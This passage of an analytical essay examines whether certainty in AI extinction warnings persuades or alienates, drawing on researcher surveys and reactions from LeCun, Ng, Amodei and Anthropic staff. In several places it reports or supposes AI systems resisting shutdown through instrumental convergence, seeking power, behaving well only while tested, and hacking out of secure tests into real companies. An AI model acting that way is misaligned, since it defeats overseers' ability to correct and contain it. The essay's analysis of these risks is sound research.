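The groups started with similar estimates, but newcomers changed theirs the most, and their confidence in their answers also rose the most. This fits the idea that certainty works best on people who have little other information, but it fits equally well with the others having heard the arguments before. The fall among the experts came from just two people, so it could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, for example that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing.

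The increase is encouraging for MIRI because the audience also heard objections, and objections had lowered people's estimates in the AI Impacts poll. At Harvard, though, Soares was there to answer them. The average attendee still left thinking the odds were close to even, far short of the book's near-certainty.

The study cannot show how much of the change was due to Soares's arguments, let alone to his certainty. The audience was self-selected, there was no control group, and about half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results. Although they answered anonymously, people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard for an hour. Soares, who co-authored the study, also had an obvious interest in a positive result. Randomly assigning people to hear Soares argue for near-certainty, or to hear somebody use the same arguments to defend a probability of 20%,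 would fix most of these problems.

### Do moderates face more pressure to be accurate?

The calculation above started from even odds that a speaker was calibrated. Buck Shlegeris's *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (2025) gives a reason to start with lower odds for people who campaign as MIRI does. He uses "moderates" for people like himself who try to get AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures, and "radicals" for people who want costly restrictions on AI development, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI.

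Shlegeris spends his time trying to persuade AI company staff, who know the subject well and will think less of him if he bluffs. They can question any step in his argument, and he often learns from them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know little about AI, and first have to get their attention. He thinks speaking to these audiences rewards sounding confident and repeating slogans, and gives radicals little reason to be calibrated. He presents the effect as large, but says it isn't a strong reason to think moderates have the better strategy.

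If a listener accepted this and thought that only one in four radical campaigners was calibrated, a campaigner's certainty would be almost worthless as evidence. After hearing "certain", the listener would see a 3% chance that the speaker was calibrated and a 13% chance that the claim was true.

In the comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky replied that moderates face a pressure of their own because they are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". He cited a report from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, that gave a median date of around 2050 for human-level AI, and another report that estimated the risk at 5%. If he is right, hedging is not a reliable sign of calibration either, since someone who wants to seem reasonable will say 5% whatever the evidence.

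Others noted that his reply misdated the first report and misdescribed a step in the second, and he accepted factual corrections. One commenter, who later withdrew the comment, complained that he kept attacking the 2050 date without mentioning the report's wide margin of error. Another accused him of having wrongly expected AI to go from barely capable of intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. His defenders pointed out that he had at least said publicly that 2050 was too late. Both sides can therefore find support in his twenty years of bold predictions.

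The strongest criticism of Shlegeris's argument was that he may be choosing work for its good feedback rather than its importance. Physicists also have expert audiences and quick feedback, but that doesn't make physics the right thing to work on. Persuading a company to adopt a cheap safety measure is easier than changing how the world governs AI, and easier problems come with better feedback. Commenters also warned that moderates who get feedback from company staff learn to share their assumptions, and that it is hard to think badly of people one likes. Shlegeris had acknowledged that working with companies can make moderates too friendly to them.

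According to one commenter, when Yudkowsky says that his opponents' errors were obvious, people who already lean towards his view become more confident, people who disagree remain unpersuaded because they don't share his premises, and undecided onlookers are put off. This is only an impression, but it matches what the calculation predicts for admirers and strangers.

Several commenters on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* wanted to separate moderate beliefs and manners from moderate demands. One imagined a PauseAI donor who still cares whether well-informed defenders of Anthropic's strategy consider them well informed. Such a donor would still feel much of the pressure to be accurate that Shlegeris values, even while campaigning for a halt. MIRI could seek the same pressure by asking its best-informed critics to check what it plans to tell Congress.

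## What machine-learning researchers believe about extinction risk

MIRI's best-informed critics include the researchers who build and study machine-learning systems. A politician who hears that AI will kill everyone may well ask one of these researchers whether it is true. Surveys suggest that very few would say yes, but that most would not call the danger negligible.

### What the newer surveys asked

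Many researchers now want AI development to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In a large 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys may have differed in their respondents and questions, so the real shift could be smaller than these figures suggest.

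Staff at AI companies have moved in the same direction. Their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures and warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. But people can want a slowdown because they worry about cyberattacks or lost jobs, so neither the letter nor the survey shows how likely researchers think extinction is.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains figures that sound closer to the book's claim, but they include catastrophes far smaller than extinction. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study, a method in which participants usually see how the group answered and can then revise their own ratings. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe could mean a million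 deaths, about 1/8,000 of the toll of extinction, or $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused.

Few researchers name extinction as their greatest worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers collected in mid-2024 from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. Of the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The team's summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK), calls this a corrective to media hype and notes that existential risk was not among the top ten worries.

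Existential risk ranked low partly because of how the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" fears (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together with existential risk, these categories come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Merging related categories would also raise the percentages for other worries, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

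The question also measures how researchers rank their concerns, not how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Similarly, most American voters who think extinction is likely don't rank AI among their top issues.

Researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public, but many also see serious risks. O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey they cite, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the American public about AI's effects on society, but both groups wanted more regulation. They also cite a survey in which Bao, Calice and Brossard classed 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits, about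 twice the share among the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, known as LEAP, about the future of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median member expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast is about how much AI will change society and doesn't address whether humanity will survive.

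Some of the panel's numbers are easy to misread. The institute reworded a finding about rapid AI progress after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected. The finding was that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to say, in 2030, that rapid progress best described what had happened, not that rapid progress by 2030 had a 23% probability.

### The 2023 estimates of extinction

The best figures from a broad sample on the chance of extinction itself date from October 2023. They come from a survey by AI Impacts, the research group that also polled Americans about arguments for AI risk. In its October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the group said that results from a 2024 repeat were "coming soon", but it doesn't appear to have released them.

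*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before they were surveyed. Each researcher received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean |
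|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, almost exactly the figures in the first row. Without the highest answer, the mean falls to about 9% and the median stays at 5%. So a campaigner who says "the average researcher puts the risk at 16%" is quoting a number that most researchers would consider too high.

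The wording of the questions also changed the answers, sometimes illogically. Researchers gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, even though the second includes the first. The difference in means is too large to be due to chance. Mentioning loss of control probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

Nearly all the researchers also answered a question closer to the book's claim. They had to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then assign probabilities to outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. Only one researcher in ten gave it 25% or more.

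Doubt that anyone would build a superintelligence cannot explain the low answers to this question, because the question assumed that very capable AI would exist. That doubt could explain low answers to the questions in the table, even from researchers who accepted the book's argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim could still be compatible with researchers' views, because it covers only present methods. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Some researchers may expect safer methods to arrive before human-level AI does, but nobody seems to have asked them how likely everyone would be to die if that did not happen.

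The researchers' estimates cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and people could lose control of their future permanently and still be alive. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the estimates. The median researcher's probability that everyone dies could therefore be well below 5%, which would widen the gap between researchers and the book.

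It could also be lower because people are bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought most about the subject give slightly higher estimates than the rest. This answers the rounding problem well, but it doesn't show that most researchers had a settled estimate before being asked.

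The figures are also three years old, and AI has improved enormously since, but earlier progress did not make researchers more afraid of extinction. Their median estimates of extinction risk did not change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the date by which they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the first of the three questions. The median answer was 10%, and 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Language models learn from what people write, so their answers are not independent evidence about the danger. But a congressional aide who asks a chatbot will probably get a number much closer to the researchers' than to the book's.

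### Who chose to answer

Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and the rest may have thought differently. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

If researchers who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up about a third of all researchers, although they were about half of those who answered. The median would then be below 5%, but a large minority of the field would still see a substantial risk.

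AI Impacts gives good reasons to think the bias was smaller than this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about extinction. Some of the bias may have lowered the estimates, since people who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to give higher estimates.

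Non-response is a bigger problem for the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Researchers' scepticism about the book's conclusion should carry less weight if it comes from unfamiliarity with the book's reasoning. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether it does by asking 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety. Most were academics who had published at a leading conference, and about ten were AI safety researchers.

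One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. This helps explain why an AI with no hostility toward people might still resist being switched off. Among Field's experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

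Experts who knew more were more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who weren't. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, explaining a few concepts might persuade many researchers, and campaigners would have little need to sound certain.

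But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn its vocabulary. The correlations are consistent with both this and Field's explanation. They are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The ten or so safety researchers, who know the terms and work on AI's risks, could have produced much of this correlation by themselves.

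Field also ran an experiment that could have helped to decide between the two explanations. Each expert read a short passage chosen at random, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant, and the warnings raised concern no more than the article did. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took only five minutes, which is too little time to get to know a field.

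Some participants clearly understood a warning and rejected it. One objected that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", while another complained about extending trends from a graph. Explaining instrumental convergence further would probably not have satisfied either.

The much larger 2023 survey is harder to reconcile with Field's explanation. If ignorance kept estimates low, researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human AI should have given much lower estimates, but their median matched everyone else's. None of the ten self-described experts in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* became more worried after hearing Soares. Ignorance may explain why some researchers dismiss the danger entirely, but it does not seem to explain why so few of them expect everyone to die.

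The kind of AI a researcher imagines may matter more. The experts in Field's study tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that would develop drives of its own. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly found that 5% of researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

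### Between certain death and no danger

Most researchers think extinction is far less likely than the book claims. A few come close to its near-certainty, such as Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%. But every version of the survey question produced a median of 5% or 10%, and wording and non-response cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Critics of the survey think even these results are too high. An opponent of regulation can therefore say truthfully that most AI researchers disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares.

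The gap between researchers and those who consider the risk negligible is smaller in percentage points, but it matters more for most proposed laws. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, puts the risk at effectively zero. In a 2023 survey, 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 38% gave them at least 10%, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. This gap is more vulnerable to bias than the first, because the true median could be only 1% or 2% if worried researchers were moderately overrepresented. Even a risk that low would be a strong reason to require safety tests.

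Many researchers think catastrophic risks deserve concern but are generally overstated. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A moderate campaigner could probably recruit these people to support a bill on safety testing, but would have to disown the claim that everyone will die.

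Researchers may also be quick to attribute that claim to ignorance. When Grace and colleagues asked how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

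## How technical experts respond to the unhedged message

A researcher who thinks extinction warnings come from ignorance is unlikely to help the people giving them. That matters because legislators rely on researchers' testimony, since few can judge for themselves whether a safety test measures anything useful. A law that requires testing also needs people to design the tests. And a politician who would rather not regulate AI can defend a no vote by naming famous researchers who oppose the bill.

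A single such opponent can have a lot of influence. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, argued publicly against California's SB 1047 in 2024. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he chose her as one of the experts to advise the state on what to do instead, and their report helped shape SB 53. But Li objected to the bill's contents, such as developers' liability for what other people did with their models, so milder talk about extinction would not have answered her objections.

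The unhedged message does damage only if it changes what researchers do. It might turn a supporter of regulation into an opponent, or draw into politics someone who already disagreed but would otherwise have stayed out. If it only annoys people who were campaigning against regulation anyway, it doesn't hurt the case for regulation. So what a researcher believed beforehand matters as much as how angrily they respond.

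### Researchers who reject the risk

Yann LeCun has argued since at least 2019, long before the book came out, that an AI would have no drive to dominate people because it never went through the evolution that gave animals such drives. Yudkowsky was already making his case by then, so LeCun may have been responding to an earlier version of it, but they disagree about how AI works, not only about tone.

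A campaigner who talked about jobs instead of extinction would still face opposition from LeCun. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports that LeCun has attacked company heads who warn of mass unemployment.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, is another long-standing sceptic. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) writes that he respects the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is more worried about organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. His example is a large British study, apparently the Social Change Lab trial.

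Ng therefore objects more to the softer strategy than to the absolutist one. This fits Soares's claim that people notice when advocates choose an argument for its effect. But although Ng respects the absolutists, he doesn't support them politically. In the same letter, he backs a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development. He also compares exaggerated fear of AI to the fear of nuclear power, a fear he blames for millions of early deaths from air pollution.

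Ng also recalls that "doomsayers" were pushing the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and that "our community beat it back". This suggests that the message gave people who already disagreed something to organise against. But the evidence is only one sentence of recollection, and Ng had other reasons to fight. He thinks big AI companies use talk of danger to hold back open-source competitors.

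Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models (ones that anyone can download and run), is more like the people a moderate campaigner might recruit. Writing on Interconnects after Coxon's resignation, he said he thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he did want people to debate the chances of other disasters, such as AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. He also wanted AI companies to be more open with outside scientists, and thought they should face punishment for crimes, even unintentional ones.

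Lambert thinks the episode was very bad for people with views like his. He expects those who want faster development to cite the "mass delusion" of doomers as a reason to ignore all safety work, and he sees little room left for anyone who worries about AI but not about extinction. This is the most plausible form of the alienation argument, because Lambert wants some of what moderate campaigners want and thinks extinction warnings make it harder to get.

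A hedge would not have satisfied Lambert, however. Coxon said "could" and Hubinger gave a probability, but Lambert still counts "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" among the most extreme views of AI risk. Newport, a computer scientist and writer, was similarly hostile to Hubinger's hedged estimate. Both object to the subject of extinction itself, not only to claims of certainty.

### Researchers who accept the danger but not the certainty

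Certainty matters more to researchers who already take extinction seriously. Buck Shlegeris reviewed the book the day after it was published, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (Shlegeris, 2025). He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares often say everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but that they also frequently state or imply the title's claim without the caveat about techniques. He has a lot of sympathy for the first claim but isn't persuaded by the second.

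The difference matters for regulation. If the danger comes from today's techniques, then funding for safety research, or rules that give researchers time to develop better techniques, could save lives. Without the caveat, only a permanent ban would. Shlegeris still recommended the book to lay readers despite the overstatement, but he might be unusually tolerant because he knows the people involved and has spent years arguing with them.

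The fullest reply from an AI company is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei describes the usual argument for expecting doom, in which engineers train an AI on a wide variety of tasks. Because gaining power helps with nearly all of them, the AI learns a general tendency to seek power, applies it to the real world and pushes humanity aside.

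Amodei objects that this treats a vague argument about incentives as if it were a proof. The argument assumes, for example, that an AI would pursue only one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers instead find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from. Amodei thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a neat story about AI behaviour turns out to be wrong.

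He also rejects the view, which he attributes to LeCun, that an AI could no more turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner could, because there is nowhere for the impulse to come from. He writes that a model might learn rebellion from science fiction, or decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals. He considers such failures a real risk, but thinks first principles do not show that they are inevitable or even probable. Axios reports that in 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, a phrase that could cover much more than extinction.

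The two sides disagree about how much people can learn from weaker systems, so neither could resolve the dispute by changing its tone. If AI behaviour is too messy to predict from theory, as Amodei argues, engineers should test their models and fix what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer, which appears in the discussion of Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that an AI people can safely test has no realistic chance of killing everyone and knows it. Its good behaviour may not carry over to the AI that has to be safe, which will see that it does have the chance. Amodei accepts part of this, noting that dangerous behaviour might not show up in testing or small-scale use.

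Amodei separately objects to the tone. He tells people to "avoid doomerism", by which he means treating doom as inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. His impression is that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He says they used off-putting language and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarised and gridlocked.

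He offers no evidence that these voices caused the backlash. Near the end of the essay, he also attributes the lack of regulation to money, saying that AI is worth trillions of dollars and that this makes even the simplest restraints hard to impose. Companies would presumably have resisted costly rules even if advocates had used milder language. In his reply to the essay, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls "doomerism" a slur and disputes that pessimists are to blame for the backlash.

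Amodei still supports regulation, even if the extreme voices alienated him. He asks for limited rules now, such as requiring companies to disclose what they know about their models, and says there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be necessary. He may prefer limited rules for reasons other than MIRI's messaging, since the halt MIRI wants would stop his company's main work.

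### What the evidence on alienation consists of

Much of the evidence that extreme claims put researchers off is secondhand and comes from people who worry about AI themselves. FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the movement's mistakes, nine experts complained that it relied too much on abstract argument, and eight thought it was too insular. Four thought some people were pushing views that were too extreme or weird, and the criticisms included Yudkowsky being too confident that things would go wrong. One expert explicitly disagreed with that worry.

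Four of the 17 people interviewed expressed this opinion, but that doesn't measure how common it is, because the interviews didn't cover every subject and many of the others may never have considered the question. Everyone interviewed was at least partly convinced that AI posed an existential risk, so the interviews left out the researchers whom extreme views had supposedly driven away. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism. The interviews took place well before the book came out.

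David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told an interviewer that advocates were too scared of sensational language such as "AI might take over". He thought such language got attention and explained the concern clearly. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he says that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

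People often compare very different groups in the AI debate to religions. Amodei makes the comparison about doomers. Lambert says his friends outside the leading companies widely agree that staff at those companies, especially Amodei's company, Anthropic, work with "a religious energy". An outsider who finds Anthropic's hedged warnings cultish will probably feel the same about MIRI's. A campaigner who adds a probability to the extinction warning may therefore only sound more like Anthropic and less like MIRI, when that outsider distrusts both.

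Transformer attributes much of the distrust to how AI safety researchers work. Many publish on LessWrong instead of submitting papers to journals or conferences, and they often share funders, offices and homes. When Krueger asked people outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. These habits could put academics off even if everyone quoted careful probabilities. Overconfidence also plays a part. Krueger has written that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established researchers to think its users are very sure of themselves and know very little.

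Researchers' silence about extinction risk is also easy to mistake for alienation. By 2022, some people close to MIRI were arguing that machine-learning researchers hardly discussed the danger because it sounded like science fiction and because raising it could seem like an attack on colleagues' work. They wanted everyone to be much blunter so that the subject would stop seeming strange. On this view, researchers stayed away because too few people spoke plainly, whereas the alienation argument holds that blunt warnings drove them away. Both explanations could be true of different researchers, but the first supports blunter warnings and the second supports more measured ones.

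Young researchers have entered AI safety regardless of what older academics thought. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Better-funded jobs and rapid progress in AI probably explain most of this growth, so it does not show that the unhedged message attracts people. But the growth does make it hard to believe that the message has ruined the reputation of the whole field.

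None of these sources measures how many researchers the unhedged message has turned against regulation. Field's small experiment comes closer. It found that reading warnings about advanced technology did not make AI experts less concerned, but it did not test whether they would support a bill. A direct test would randomly assign researchers to read an absolutist or a hedged warning, then invite all of them to sign a real statement in favour of safety standards. A lower signing rate in the absolutist group would show that the message's certainty reduces support for regulation.

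### The employees' letter

By July 2026 many of the people building AI were publicly asking for help to slow it down. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines. Barak signed too, so his dislike of campaigners' comparisons with Nazis evidently didn't stop him from supporting a request for government action.

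The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. It opens with the hope that AI could make the future dramatically better, and it does not repeat the absolutist claim or mention extinction. It also does not ask any company to slow down immediately. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause but did want the option of one.

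The request could still help MIRI. The companies want a neutral party to verify that their rivals have slowed down too, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. An international halt would need the same kind of verification, so a government that granted the request would be better able to enforce the halt MIRI wants, even if the signatories reject the book's certainty.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Amodei's name was on it too, so OpenAI and Anthropic employees could sign without much fear for their jobs. That makes their signatures weaker evidence of independent conviction than Coxon's resignation. Nobody has published how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign, or why.

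Signing also did not commit anyone to slowing down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed in July and wrote in September that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development. But OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Some signatories' comments suggest that what they had seen at work influenced them more than a campaign did. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. Dawn Song of Meta pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, said progress had surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions. The timing also fits, since the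 letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Krueger thought many things had contributed to "a general sense of uneasiness". Willison (2026) read the letter as a response to fierce competition and to AI speeding up its own development.

But people who sign a public letter have good reason to stress evidence, because it sounds more respectable than saying that a book or a friend persuaded them. They could also have learned from advocacy how to interpret the evidence. An engineer who has never heard of recursive self-improvement might see an AI that writes most of its company's code as a productivity gain, while one who knows the argument might see it as a warning.

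### The researchers who backed Coxon

Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic went further than the letter. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, as saying that AI developers do believe their technology could cause extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and had just joined its board, also gave a warning that week. The table compares these statements, and OpenAI researcher Leo Gao's comment on the July letter, with those in the book.

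| Speaker | Outcome | Confidence | Condition or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | No hedge | If anyone builds superintelligence by present methods |
| Gao | Humanity does not survive (implied) | No hedge | Unless people coordinate to slow the race |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control, then the deaths of most people | "Expect" for the loss of control, "could" for the deaths | If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment |
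| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | "Could" | Possibly within a few years |

Gao comes closest to the absolutist claim, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Christiano is closer to the book than his wording first suggests. Like the book's warning, his depends on how people build superintelligence, and he expects people to lose control permanently if that condition is met. He is less sure only about how many people would die.

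Hubinger's estimate, like Hinton's, allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, so he could agree with much more of the book than the figure suggests. He has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one, which is compatible with such agreement. But he has not said that he agrees to that extent, and a senator could not infer it from his post.

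None of these people simply endorsed MIRI's campaign. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, while Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Marks said he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks both stayed at Anthropic while it was building more powerful AI. They could hardly justify staying if they thought the company's success would certainly kill everyone.

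According to Nolan, Marks said he was concerned because researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He also pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies without being asked to. He could not have cited the attack on Hugging Face before July 2026, so his argument was stronger than it would have been earlier.

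He added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. If so, it may be because they see more of the evidence, including models the public hasn't seen, or because many of them joined years ago, when safety was a common reason to work at such a company. A survey that followed the same employees over several years could show whether they became more worried after promotion or had been worried from the start.

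Hubinger's history supports the second explanation. He worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and in the FAR.AI interviews he defended MIRI's early theoretical research, arguing that nobody then had AI systems capable enough for useful experiments. In the same interviews he criticised Conjecture, another campaigning group, for opposing sensible policies because they did not go far enough. He is a former colleague of Yudkowsky's rather than a converted sceptic, and he still shares much of Yudkowsky's concern, though he states it as a probability and prefers a milder remedy.

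His case is part of a larger pattern. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with helping to bring them into the field. Advocacy seems to have recruited many of them years ago, and the evidence of 2026 then gave them a reason to speak publicly. Nobody knows whether Yudkowsky's certainty helped to recruit them or whether they were drawn by his arguments without sharing his certainty.

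Their support is also weak evidence about the researchers whom the same writing repelled, who are unlikely to work on a safety team at Anthropic. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, but he isn't sure they are a majority. The alienated researchers, if there are many, are more likely to be in universities, open-source projects or product teams, where nobody has asked them why they stay out of the debate.

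## Dismissal as doomerism, hype or self-interest

A university researcher who asks Congress for safety tests may have to defend a prediction of human extinction that they never made. The word "doomer" makes this easy because it can mean either someone who thinks AI is likely to cause extinction or, more loosely, anyone who wants AI companies to slow down or obey new rules.

Suppose a senator proposes compulsory tests for new AI models, and an opponent replies that doomers have predicted the end of the world for years and been wrong every time. That may be a fair reply to someone who named a date, but the tests could be worth having even if the chance of extinction were 1%, or zero, as long as they caught models that help criminals hack hospitals. Philosophers call the opponent's reply a weak man argument, because it attacks a position that real people hold but that the case for testing doesn't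 depend on. Unlike a straw man, which is a position nobody holds, a weak man can be backed up with real quotes, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an easy source of them.

"Doomer" is now commonly used loosely. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections, have called the whole AI safety community "doomers". The super PACs' backers include Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with President Trump. Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, complains that Democrats supported calls for regulation and a slowdown from the heads of the leading AI companies. The column has "Doomers" in its headline, so the word apparently now extends to the people building the technology.

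### Panic and prophecy

In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) objects that people who want a comprehensive AI law treat AI as a single technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. This objection doesn't depend on extinction being impossible. In its strongest form, it is that frightened legislators will hurriedly write one broad law that suits none of these uses. Lind would instead rely mainly on existing laws, modified where necessary.

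Lind claims support from both Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies that release dangerous products. But she also wrote, in the post Lind quotes, that "we can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside enforcing existing laws, which is compatible with supporting a new AI law.

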